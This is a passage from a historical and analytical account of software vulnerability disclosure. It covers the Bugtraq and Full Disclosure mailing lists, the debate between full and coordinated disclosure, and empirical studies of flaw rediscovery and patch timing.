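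SecurityFocus also sold a service called DeepSight, which gave companies early warning of threats. On 17 July 2002 Symantec, best known for its antivirus software, announced that it would buy SecurityFocus for $75 million in cash. InternetNews reported that Symantec was particularly interested in the database and DeepSight.

Symantec's disclosure policy was much more cautious than Bugtraq's. It gave users 30 days to apply a patch and let the company's researchers share detailed exploit code only with trusted colleagues. Symantec and the SecurityFocus staff promised that Bugtraq would keep its existing policy, but many subscribers were unconvinced. One proposed testing the promise by checking how often a flaw appeared on the list before Symantec had a fix for it.

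Others were angry about the money. Greene (2002) observed in *The Register* that SecurityFocus had received valuable exploits from subscribers for free and then sold them. One contributor suggested a licence to stop companies from profiting from such posts. Greene, who disclosed that he was friendly with people at SecurityFocus, was not very sympathetic. He said nobody had promised the contributors anything, and he saw no problem so long as the information stayed free to everyone.

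But free access is less useful if paying customers get the information first. In March 2003 Thomas Kristensen, chief technology officer of the Danish firm Secunia, accused SecurityFocus of deliberately delaying and partly censoring posts since the sale, while informing its customers in advance. He said that only companies paying more than $30,000 could get the early information (Fisher, 2003, *Security Mailing Lists Come Under Fire*). SecurityFocus did not respond to Fisher's request for comment.

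Kristensen was launching a competing list at the time, and he gave no dated examples in the article. There is better evidence for the delays than for the motive. Researchers later noticed that nobody approved posts at weekends, and that information from some of the waiting posts had already gone into DeepSight. That could have happened without a plan to hold posts back. If Symantec's analysts read submissions as they arrived and the moderator approved them on Monday, paying customers would learn of a flaw two days before everyone else. The harm to other subscribers would be the same whether or not the delay was deliberate. Bugtraq was founded on the idea that everyone got the news at once, and that was hard to guarantee when the list was moderated by a company that sold a warning service.

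### The Full Disclosure list

Some subscribers had left before the sale. Len Rose created a rival list, Full Disclosure, on 9 July 2002, and John Cartwright, who wrote its *Mailing List Charter*, administered it. This was eight days before Symantec announced the purchase, although people often describe the list as a protest against Symantec. The founders said that Bugtraq had clearly stood for the immediate and full release of security information under Chasin, but had changed over the years, in some people's view for the worse.

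People disagreed about how much had changed. On 11 July Simon Richter wrote that he liked Bugtraq's arrangement, which he believed gave people about two weeks to fix a flaw before the details leaked out. A poster called Blue Boar (2002) replied that Bugtraq had no such arrangement. Its moderator did not hold posts, he said, and a finder could surprise a vendor there as easily as on any other list. Cartwright (2002) thought it mattered most who decided, and on the new list that responsibility would rest with the individual rather than an organisation.

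Full Disclosure was unmoderated at first. Greene reported that within hours it was filling with members' opinions, so it soon had the problem that had led Chasin to moderate Bugtraq. But new flaws sometimes appeared on Full Disclosure hours or days before they passed through Bugtraq's queue, according to the *Security Mailing List Archive*, which keeps copies of both lists. Secunia later hosted and sponsored Full Disclosure.

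Cartwright ran the Full Disclosure mailing list for almost twelve years and dealt with many legal threats. He had always assumed that a vendor's demand to delete large amounts of material would finally bring it down, but the demand came from a researcher. Cartwright announced the closure on 19 March 2014 in *Administrivia* (Cartwright, 2014). Infosecurity Magazine's *Full Disclosure Mailing List Shuts Down* quoted him as unwilling to take "a virtual hatchet to the list archives on the whim of an individual".

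The list was back within a week. Fyodor, who runs the archive site, offered his help, and Cartwright told him to start a replacement if he wanted one. Fyodor (2014) announced it on 25 March in *Full Disclosure Mailing List*, saying the old list had carried more than 91,500 posts. He argued that researchers still needed a mailing list, though some people thought they could simply tweet links to advisories on their own sites. A list leaves copies in many places, he wrote, which makes it harder to censor or quietly alter later. The new list would be lightly moderated and would support researchers' right to decide how to disclose the flaws they found. He added that he was used to legal threats and usually ignored them.

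### Bugtraq's silence and relaunch

By 2019 Symantec had stopped updating the public vulnerability database, and on 24 February 2020 it stopped approving posts to Bugtraq without explanation. That April the consulting firm Accenture acquired SecurityFocus and other parts of Symantec's security business. On 15 January 2021 subscribers received a message saying that Bugtraq was closing because it had not been given priority. People objected, and two days later Accenture wrote that the list would continue, but no other message followed for more than five years.

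By then many finders could report flaws elsewhere. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* attributes the list's slow decline partly to bug bounty programmes. When Bugtraq began, nearly all vendors treated security research as hostile, and if a vendor ignored a finder, the finder had few other ways to be heard. A large vendor might now reply, pay for the report and publish an advisory crediting the finder.

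In August 2026 the security researcher Jonathan Brossard announced that he had bought SecurityFocus and the Bugtraq name. He relaunched the list on 7 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and added a second list for AI security research and formal proofs. He said the mission was still "full disclosure, researcher-first, no corporate filter." According to a press release from Bugtraq (2026), the public vulnerability databases contained over 120,000 references to the old list and its website.

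Jeff Moss, who founded DEF CON, welcomed the list but thought the community still had to work out whether it should follow full or coordinated disclosure. Hayes had considered the question settled in 1994, but even then 8LGM were using Bugtraq to announce flaws while withholding the exploits. A finder who has finished coordinating with a vendor can post the result to a list with either policy. The choice matters when a flaw has no patch yet. Under Brossard's slogan, the finder could publish it immediately, while most vendors today would expect the finder to wait.

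It is unclear whether finders have returned to Bugtraq. The coverage in August was about the launch, and the messages that attracted attention, Brossard's announcement and Moss's welcome, disclosed no flaws. Sceptics pointed out that there had been few alternatives to Bugtraq in 1993, and one expected AI systems to flood the list with automated submissions. There is clearer evidence that finders use the rival list, Full Disclosure, where Zac Lohrenz posted an advisory on 18 November 2026 about a Fastly product that filters traffic to websites. The reported flaw had no CVE identifier yet, and Fastly disputed the finding.

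## Does publishing flaws make users safer?

Locksmiths argued about publishing flaws before programmers did. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened two of Britain's most trusted locks without their keys, and people objected that such demonstrations taught burglars. Hobbs (1853) replied in a book on lock construction that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". If so, keeping flaws secret mostly misleads the honest people who buy the locks.

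Hobbs could not count the burglars who already knew a lock's flaws. Software researchers have somewhat better evidence, because some vendors record who reported a flaw and when, and security companies record attacks. But for years, supporters and opponents of disclosure argued with hardly any figures.

### The case for publishing

Levy defended Bugtraq mainly by pointing to what users could do with the details of a flaw. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security for general readers, focused more on vendors. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier (2007) argued that secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find flaws themselves and vendors will spend money fixing flaws nobody has heard of. He thought both assumptions were false.

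Schneier distrusted vendors for an economic reason. When an attacker uses a flaw, the users suffer most of the damage, so the vendor gains little from an expensive repair, but bad publicity does hurt the vendor. In his account, vendors ignored private reports, dismissed flaws announced without details as "theoretical", and began to fix flaws only when researchers published the full details. SCO's response to 8LGM in 1994 partly fits this account.

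By 2007, finders normally gave the vendor a head start before publishing. Schneier thought this was a good idea, but only as long as the vendor knew that the finder could publish anyway.

Published details can also help users put pressure on their own employers. *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, a column by writers of the security handbook *Hacking Exposed*, describes readers who had used such details to persuade their chief information officers to take security seriously. The columnists had a book to sell, but Klaus had made the same point about Bugtraq.

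### Ranum and Culp on arming attackers

Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the earliest firewalls, attacked full disclosure in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in July 2000. He was still arguing against it in 2007, when CSO magazine published his essay alongside Schneier's. In a Bugtraq post announcing the two essays, *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, smcalearney (2007) summarised Ranum's view that disclosure was a marketing ploy by vendors, was never really designed to improve security, and had achieved only a "grey-market economy in exploits".

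Even if Ranum is right about the motives, users could still benefit, because a finder who publishes for attention may force a repair. His point about the market is harder to dismiss because it concerns what happens after publication. Microsoft's David LeBlanc, in the company blog post *Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits* (2007), agreed with Ranum that many people were "busy being part of the problem" but said that both essayists were at least partly wrong.

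Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, gave more specific evidence in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). In the previous year, the worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda had spread through computers running Windows, Linux and Solaris. Culp pointed out that people had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw the worms used. The worms followed the published techniques, and some contained the same exploit code and even the same file names. Culp blamed the criminals who wrote the worms but said the security community had given them the blueprints.

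He then answered the usual arguments for publishing such instructions:

- **Administrators need the details.** Culp said that they need only a patch or a workaround, just as someone with a headache can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.
- **Details persuade users to act.** Vendors had released patches for these flaws as much as a year before the worms appeared, and few people had installed them.
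- **Publicity makes vendors more open.** If discussing a flaw openly always led to attacks, Culp warned, vendors would have to find other ways to protect their customers.

Culp objected to publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw, but he still wanted finders to publish which products it affected, how much damage it could do and what users should do about it.

Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), which was itself hostile to the essay. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft's security team of blaming others for its own mistakes. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) described Microsoft as leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws.

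Those replies were mostly about Microsoft, but Culp's own account contains a better objection. Vendors had patched these flaws long before the worms appeared, so a longer embargo would not have stopped the worms. An attacker could also have worked out each flaw from its patch, as Strickland had warned SCO. Even so, the copied file names show that some worm writers relied on ready-made code instead. An earlier study by Browne and colleagues, described in Eric Rescorla's paper (discussed below), found relatively few intrusions while only a description of a flaw was public, and far more once attackers had a tool. This evidence supports Culp on exploit code, but it has much less bearing on whether to warn users of a flaw that has no patch yet.

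### Rescorla's challenge to both sides

Schneier and Culp both assumed that researchers should look for flaws and get them fixed. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He imagined a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw in a widely used program, and compared what happens if she reports it with what happens if she tells nobody.

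If a researcher reports a flaw she has found, the vendor releases a patch and an advisory together. Attackers then learn of the flaw and attack users who are slow to install the patch. The damage from these attacks is the public harm. If she keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it does no damage. But an attacker may find it and use it in secret for a while, and the damage from that is the private harm. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor publishes a patch, and the public harm follows anyway.

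Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. Reporting it reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (private harm + public harm) > public harm.

If *p* is 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. This argument applies as much to coordinated disclosure as to publication on Bugtraq, because Rescorla assumed that the patch and the advisory came out on the same day.

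To estimate *p*, Rescorla asked whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws. If a program contains a limited number, discoveries should become rarer as people find and fix them. He found no reliable decline in discoveries for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they were introduced, and only 1999, of the four years he tested, showed a clear decline. There might therefore be so many flaws that two people would hardly ever find the same one.

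Rescorla also fitted a curve to all 1,391 usable entries in his data, which came from a public index of flaws called ICAT. The curve implied that a flaw went undiscovered for 48.6 months on average, or had a 22% chance of being found in any given year. At that rate, other people would find most flaws within a few years, which makes the case for reporting them much stronger. This was his most favourable result for disclosure, and he thought it was biased in that direction.

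But Rescorla argued that harm later is better than harm now, just as economists value a dollar today above a dollar next year. If people discount future harm by 3% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when discovery by an attacker would be at least 12% worse than discovery by a researcher. At 12% a year, it would have to be about 52% worse. He doubted that the difference was so large, because he thought attackers who used a flaw widely would soon get caught. He also cited an estimate that flaws leaked out about a month after their discovery.

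He admitted that his data were poor, and he had no measure of how many people were looking for flaws. If that number grew every year, searchers could have kept finding flaws at a steady rate even as fewer remained. He advised spending somewhat less effort on finding flaws and more on recovering from them, and making patching faster. If most users installed patches automatically, publication would do less damage and reporting flaws would be more worthwhile.

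### Ozment's answer

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. On Bugtraq, Christopher Cramer (2004) objected that Rescorla had got his low probability by comparing a very large number of bugs with a small number of discoveries, and had ignored how people find bugs. Thor Lancelot Simon similarly argued on a cryptography mailing list, from "a lot of experience", that the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that how often bugs are rediscovered was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

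Andy Ozment, at the University of Cambridge, counted some of the flaws that more than one person had found independently. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credited more than one person with the same flaw. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, went through the bulletins from 2002 to 2004, then used the finders' own advisories and emails to check that they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws credited to anyone, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. The yearly figures ranged from 6.6% to 8.5%.

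This is a small sample, but the true figure could well be higher. It includes second finders only if they reported the flaw before Microsoft released the patch, which usually took less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited everybody. If every patch took 90 days and people kept finding flaws at the same pace, 7.7% in 90 days would become about 28% in a year. This estimate is very rough because some of the 14 flaws took much longer to patch, one of them 758 days.

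Ozment suggested several reasons why people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and they concentrate on the parts of a program that matter most for security. When someone describes a new type of mistake, others look for more examples of it. Sometimes a category of software becomes popular with researchers. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries.

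He also disputed the claim that researchers were not reducing the number of flaws. Two statistical models suggested that most of the flaws in version 2.2 of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its attention to security, had already been found. His larger follow-up study with Stuart Schechter found that the decline was slower and started later, but it did not overturn the conclusion for OpenBSD's old code.

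Ozment showed that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but that does not prove Rescorla wrong about the balance of harms. With a 7.7% chance of rediscovery, secret attacks would still need to do about 12 times as much damage as public ones for reporting the flaw to be worthwhile. At 22% a year, the rate from Rescorla's own most favourable curve, the chance of discovery within five years is about 71%. Secret attacks would then need to do only about 40% as much damage as public ones, leaving aside the discount for delay.

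### How risky is a 90-day embargo?

Most finders today don't plan to keep a flaw secret forever. They want to know how much they risk by waiting for a patch. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at a constant rate *r*. The chance that at least one of them does so during an embargo of length *T* is

1 − e^(−*rT*).

Rescorla used the same formula. In a hypothetical example, a flaw has a 5% chance of rediscovery each year, so *r* is about 0.051 per year. Ninety days is about 0.247 of a year, so the risk of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.3%.

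The finder has to weigh that 1.3% chance of rediscovery against the harm of telling every attacker about the flaw before a patch exists. Even if anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, the embargo does more harm than immediate publication only if that attacker's secret use of the flaw would be about 80 times as damaging as the attacks that publication would cause. Publication will lead some users to switch the program off and may make the vendor work faster, but with rediscovery so unlikely, these benefits would have to prevent nearly all the damage from those attacks to change the answer.

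The formula leaves out attackers who found the flaw before the finder did. The flaw in Larder, the invented library in the opening example, was three years old on day 0. At 5% a year, the chance that an attacker had already found it is up to 14%, about 11 times the risk that the embargo adds. The true chance would be lower, because some of the people who might have found the flaw would have reported it. Still, for an old flaw, attackers who already know about it are probably a greater risk than those who might find it in the next 90 days.

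The formula also assumes that *r* never changes. That assumption turns out to be badly wrong for some software.

### How often two people found the same flaw

In 2017 two research groups published much better data on rediscovery. One group included Schneier, who ten years earlier had dismissed the idea that attackers couldn't find secret flaws. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and looked for those that at least two parties had reported. They found 340, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, it was 3.5%, or two flaws out of 57.

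Such counts depend heavily on record-keeping. In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels. Some of these marked repeat reports from one person or from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, so the researchers checked the records by hand, and the rate fell. They still counted flaws found by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider. OpenSSL's records can instead make the count too low. Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the library, had gone unnoticed for about two years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014, but the records credit only Mehta.

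In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a very different collection. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a private group whose members sold exploits gave them details of 207 exploits it had developed between 2002 and 2016. They checked how many of the underlying flaws later became public. Outsiders had found and disclosed less than 1% of them after 90 days and only 5.76% after a year. Ablon reported in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation with Herr and others, that the flaws stayed private for an average of 6.9 years. A practitioner quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* thought one year was more typical.

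The table compares the share of flaws that other people had found after about 90 days with the share expected from the one-year figure if the rate of discovery were constant.

| Flaws | Found again within a year | Constant-rate prediction for 90 days | Observed at about 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private exploit collection (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.76% | 1.5% | Under 1% |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 10.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
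| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

For Chrome and Android, the model underestimates the risk of a 90-day embargo by a factor of more than three. More than 60% of second reports arrived within a month of the original. This is partly because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is public, so the records miss later rediscoveries, but that can't explain why there were so many in the early weeks. Ozment's reasons may explain it, since a new tool or a popular target can lead several people to the same flaw at about the same time. Researchers also watch each other, so some of these finders may not have been fully independent. Herr and colleagues noted that anyone following two well-known researchers in 2017 could have guessed that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look.

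Several differences between the studies help to explain the gap between less than 1% and 20%:

- **The flaws.** The exploit developers wanted flaws that they could use in an attack, and perhaps ones that would stay secret. The flaws in the other study came from reports to vendors, and probably included more that were easy to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, suggest that the type of flaw matters. It received duplicate reports for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one step below.
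- **The software.** About 60% of the flaws in RAND's collection were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source software, which anyone can read.
- **What counts as rediscovery.** Herr and colleagues counted two reports of one flaw to a vendor. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw from a private collection becoming public.
- **The amount of data.** RAND had accurate dates for only about 127 of its flaws, and did not publish the collection, so outsiders cannot check it.

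An intelligence agency deciding whether to keep a flaw for its own use should probably give more weight to RAND's figure, because the flaws it holds are likely to resemble those RAND studied. The Chrome data is a closer match for a researcher who has just reported a bug in a popular browser. Herr and colleagues disagreed with RAND's conclusion that rediscovery was so rare, but accepted that they could not say how well their own rates applied to flaws held by governments.

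Neither study directly measured how often attackers find the same flaws. The second finders in the Chrome data reported the flaws to Google, which an attacker would not do. RAND's data would not include a rival intelligence agency that found one of the flaws in its collection and kept quiet. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chromium and Firefox, points out that a report's value depends on whether an attacker would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it. A high rate of rediscovery among honest researchers can mean that attackers will soon find the flaw too, or that someone else would soon have reported it anyway.

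All these rates describe people who worked by hand or with the testing tools of the time. The rates may be far too low if many finders now run the same AI model on the same code.

### Does publicity speed up patches?

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tested Schneier's claim about vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare flaws that had become public with flaws that only the vendor knew about. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors released patches sooner than closed-source ones.

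Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering, used the data to plot how long flaws remained unpatched, and presented the curve as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. Such a curve does not adjust for differences between the flaws. If finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors worked hardest on those, private reports would appear to get faster patches even if publicity helped. Statistical adjustments can correct for differences that the researchers recorded, such as severity, but they can't rule out every other reason why a finder might publish one flaw and keep another private.

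The comparison may also understate the effect of publication. The data covered 2001 to 2003. By then CERT/CC had introduced its 45-day limit, which SCO had not faced in 1994, so many vendors that received private reports already knew the flaws would be published.

Even if the estimate is right, a faster patch does not necessarily make users safer. If Larder's timeline were 29 days shorter, the patch would arrive on day 19 instead of day 48, but every attacker could use the flaw during those 19 days. Ozment reports that an earlier paper by Arora's group found that instant disclosure made vendors quicker to patch and more likely to patch at all, but also increased attacks, so users as a whole could end up worse off.

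### Attacks before and after publication

In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra analysed alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When finders had published a flaw immediately, attacks on it started sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. The total may have been lower because the public warning led some administrators to defend themselves earlier. The results support Culp's fear that immediate publication helps attackers get started, but they don't clearly favour either side.

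In a related study with Jon Ramsey, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), they examined flaws that security researchers had sold to companies that buy them and pass them on to the vendor. Over two years of alerts, these flaws were at lower risk of exploitation than other flaws, and attacks on them were fewer and spread less widely. Like Arora's group, they could not assign flaws to a disclosure route at random. Buyers choose which flaws to pay for, and those may differ from the ones people post to a mailing list.

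Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at Symantec, studied how attackers used flaws before anyone else knew about them. *Before We Knew It* (2012) reports the results, and *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) explains the method. Bilge and Dumitras started with flaws that were already public, found the malicious files that exploited them, and searched records from 11 million computers to see when each file had first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw was publicly announced, somebody had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

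They found 18 such flaws, and nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. Rescorla had relied on an estimate of about a month and had expected attackers to be caught quickly. Hobbs's argument holds at least for these 18 flaws, because some attackers already knew about them and secrecy let them keep working undisturbed.

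After publication, however, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times, which supports Culp and Rescorla. The increase also shows why patching quickly matters so much. Vendors generally publish a flaw with its patch, so most of these later attacks could succeed only against people who had not installed it.

The method could miss many zero-day attacks because it found only those that left a recognisable file on a computer running Symantec's products and used a flaw that later became public. But 18 is a small number next to the thousands of flaws published in those years, so it would be wrong to assume that attackers usually know about a flaw before its finder does.

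Counting attacks also gives each one equal weight. Someone with a secret exploit may use it on only a few chosen targets, such as a ministry or a defence contractor, because each use risks revealing it. After publication, criminals can try the same flaw on millions of home computers. Ten attacks before publication might do more damage than ten thousand after it, but none of these studies measured damage.

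### Weighing the two risks

The observed rates weaken the case for an embargo but do not overturn it. Chrome flaws had a 9.5% chance of being rediscovered within three months. At that rate, secret attacks would have to do about ten times as much harm as immediate publication before the embargo became the worse choice. At Android's rate of 20.2%, they would have to do about five times as much. Both multiples assume that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. If only one in ten is, the multiples rise to about 105 and 50.

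That is a strong reason to give the vendor some time when there is no sign of an attack. But once attackers are using the flaw, rediscovery has already happened, and each further day of silence leaves users unable to defend themselves. The British administrators who begged CERT for a warning in 1991 were in that position.

It is much harder to say how vendors would behave if finders gave up the option of publishing. Schneier thought they would go back to ignoring reports. The vendors in Arora's data knew that CERT/CC or the finder could publish, so even the private reports carried a threat of publication. The history of SCO and Sun suggests that Schneier was at least partly right, but no large study has compared vendors who faced that threat with vendors who did not.

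Economists have tried to work out how long a vendor should have to fix a flaw before it is published. In a model that Ozment describes, Arora, Telang and Hao Xu found that setting a deadline was better for society than either instant publication or permanent secrecy. Without a deadline, vendors took too long, because working slowly saved them money while users bore the risk. The best deadline was shorter than the vendor would have chosen. Ozment criticised the model for failing to weigh the harm of early disclosure against the risk that attackers would rediscover the flaw. In another model, Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan concluded that the deadline should depend on how dangerous the flaw was, how hard it was to fix and who used the software. They also found that if a flaw affected several vendors' products, no deadline could guarantee that all of them would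 release a patch.

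## How did a deadline become the norm?

Finders and coordinators were already setting deadlines while economists modelled the ideal one. From 1999 they published rules on how long they would wait for a vendor and what they would do if it ignored them. None of the early authors gave figures to justify the number of days they chose.

### Timing the vendor's reply

In February 1999, Bugtraq's subscribers were again arguing about full disclosure. When Elias Levy, the moderator, ended the discussion, he posted a passage from an unreleased guide to the list. It advised finders to contact the vendor, ask for a reply and allow one or two weeks for it. If no reply came, they should post the flaw to Bugtraq. If the vendor did reply, the finder should estimate how long the repair should take and consider any request for more time in good faith. If the vendor kept missing the date, the finder should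 post the flaw.

Levy gave three reasons for not contacting the vendor first: the finder could not identify anyone to contact, the vendor no longer supported the product, or attackers already seemed to be using the flaw. He did not make any of this compulsory, and said he would rather people posted a flaw without telling the vendor than kept it to themselves. In 2002 Simon Richter believed that Bugtraq gave people about two weeks to fix a flaw, and he may have been thinking of this advice.

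Russ Cooper set a stricter timetable that July for NTBugtraq, a separate list about Windows flaws. *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) compares his policy with five others. Cooper reproduced each reported flaw himself, then gave the vendor 48 hours to confirm it, not counting weekends, and at most 14 days to fix it. But a finder could insist on publication at any time, and Cooper had little choice but to agree, because the finder could post the flaw elsewhere.

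Vendors accused finders of breaking rules that nobody had written down. A researcher who called himself rain forest puppy was tired of hearing "we were never given a chance" and that there was an "unwritten" standard of notice, so in June 2000 he announced a written one on Bugtraq (rain forest puppy, 2000, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*). He would follow it himself, and anyone else could copy or change it. Levy, Cooper and Chris Wysopal, a researcher at the security firm @stake, helped with the first version.

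That version allowed two days for contact and then five days before publication. He replaced it in October, after readers sent more than 400 suggestions. The new version, rain forest puppy (2000), *RFPolicy v2.0*, summed up the changes as "Less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication." It gave the vendor five working days to reply, by the finder's calendar, and an automatic reply did not count. After that, the vendor had to update the finder at least every five working days, without being asked, and credit the finder when the flaw became public. If the vendor was silent for more than five working days, the finder could publish.

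*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) gave vendors five days to reply, and told those who wanted longer that they were not technically entitled to any time. It set no limit on how long the repair could take. A vendor with a difficult flaw could have months if it kept in touch and gave plausible reasons for the delay. A vendor could also stall by sending plausible emails, although the finder could stop waiting if the reasons became unconvincing.

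He also thought vague warnings were useless. Once people knew that a flaw existed, other researchers were likely to find it, and they might not follow his policy. The policy therefore allowed the finder to publish everything if the vendor published anything about the flaw, even just a patch.

### Timing the repair

On 9 October 2000, eight days before the second RFPolicy, CERT/CC stopped waiting indefinitely for repairs and decided to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would publish sooner if attackers were using the flaw, and later if the repair meant changing an Internet standard or the core of an operating system. It told vendors the date in advance and printed any objections. Vendors did not have to reply, but they could not delay publication by not replying.

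Bugtraq probably contributed a lot to this change. CERT/CC explained that people who found flaws often felt they had to publish them themselves to force vendors to act, because they saw no qualified body doing it. By publishing on a known date, CERT/CC could put some of the same pressure on vendors without releasing exploits. It still refused to release those, saying they would help few people and harm many more. Asked why it had not chosen 30 days or 15, it answered that 45 days was already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit would not really help.

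### A failed standard

In November 2001, a month after Culp's essay on "information anarchy", Microsoft held a conference at which several companies called for a formal disclosure process. Wysopal then wrote one with Steve Christey of MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list. In February 2002 they submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards. In *Internet-Draft for "Responsible Disclosure Process" released*, Christey (2002) invited Bugtraq's readers to comment.

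The two men wanted vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days, send updates every seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. They had considered allowing five business days for the first reply, as RFPolicy did, but decided against it because working weeks and holidays differ between countries. A vendor that needed longer than 30 days had to give specific reasons, and the finder was supposed to grant extensions to any vendor acting in good faith. Vendors also had to accept reports from people who were not their customers.

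*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) differed most from RFPolicy on what a finder should do if the vendor did not answer. RFPolicy let the finder publish alone after a week of silence. The 2002 paper instead advised the finder to bring in a coordinator, who would try the vendor again, and to work with the coordinator on any announcement.

Christey and Wysopal also let the vendor ask for a grace period of up to 30 days after the patch came out. The finder would hold back details that could help someone write an exploit, so that users had time to install the patch. They warned vendors and customers that a skilled person could still work out the flaw from the patch, as Strickland had told SCO in 1994.

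They withdrew the draft on 18 March, about a month after announcing it. In *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, Fisher (2002) reported that the people in charge of security at the IETF thought the draft did not fit the body's job of writing technical standards. In a message that December, Christey said many members had questioned whether the IETF should adopt "human practices"; no comparable organisation existed for such practices.

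Another forum would have had trouble agreeing on the contents. Ten early reviewers had sent Christey 600 comments. Even 30 days' notice for the vendor was controversial, because some researchers and administrators wanted less and some vendors wanted more. Christey also worried that White House staff interested in the subject had overlooked how many finders were amateurs or lived outside the United States. These finders might never read or follow an American industry standard.

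### The Organization for Internet Safety

The companies from Microsoft's conference continued without the IETF. An early set of slides, *Toward the development of industry standards for security vulnerability handling*, listed Microsoft and five security firms, with "More to follow". In September 2002 the companies announced the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS). InternetNews' *New Industry Group to Pen Bug-Reporting Standards* listed 11 founders. Four were software or computer makers, namely Microsoft, Oracle, SGI and Caldera, which had taken over SCO's Unix business. The other seven were security companies, including @stake, Internet Security Systems (ISS) and Symantec.

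The Organization for Internet Safety (OIS) published its guidelines in July 2003 and revised them in September 2004. They gave the vendor seven days to acknowledge a report. If it did not, the finder had to send a second request, wait three more days and then turn to a coordinator or an arbitrator. The vendor also had to update the finder every week. OIS's members wanted a brief advisory published only when a remedy was ready. For 30 days after the advisory, finders could share exploit details only with people who defended systems or investigated crimes.

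Independent researchers, who found many of the flaws but had no seat in OIS, were hostile to its guidelines. At the Black Hat conference in 2003, they complained that nothing would happen to a vendor that ignored the guidelines, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process*. Bugtraq subscribers urged others not to adopt them. eWeek's *OIS Fights Internet Danger* reported that many people suspected OIS of trying to turn its rules into law. OIS said the industry should instead regulate itself.

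The complaint about accountability was fair. Under RFPolicy, a vendor that stopped talking risked publication within days, but OIS's members had replaced that risk with another round of requests. Some vendors also threatened finders. In August 2002, Hewlett-Packard invoked copyright and computer crime laws against SnoSoft, a group that had disclosed flaws in Hewlett-Packard's version of Unix. In January 2004, a US presidential advisory council recommended that vendors stop threatening finders, as Cencini and colleagues noted, but it also wanted finders never to release exploit code.

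The security companies in OIS did not treat everyone alike either. After criticism of its disclosures in 2002, ISS published a policy of telling its paying subscribers about a vulnerability one day after it told the vendor. ISS would leave out the technical details, but Shepherd objected that an attacker could buy a subscription and learn which part of a product to examine.

### Whom did "responsible" blame?

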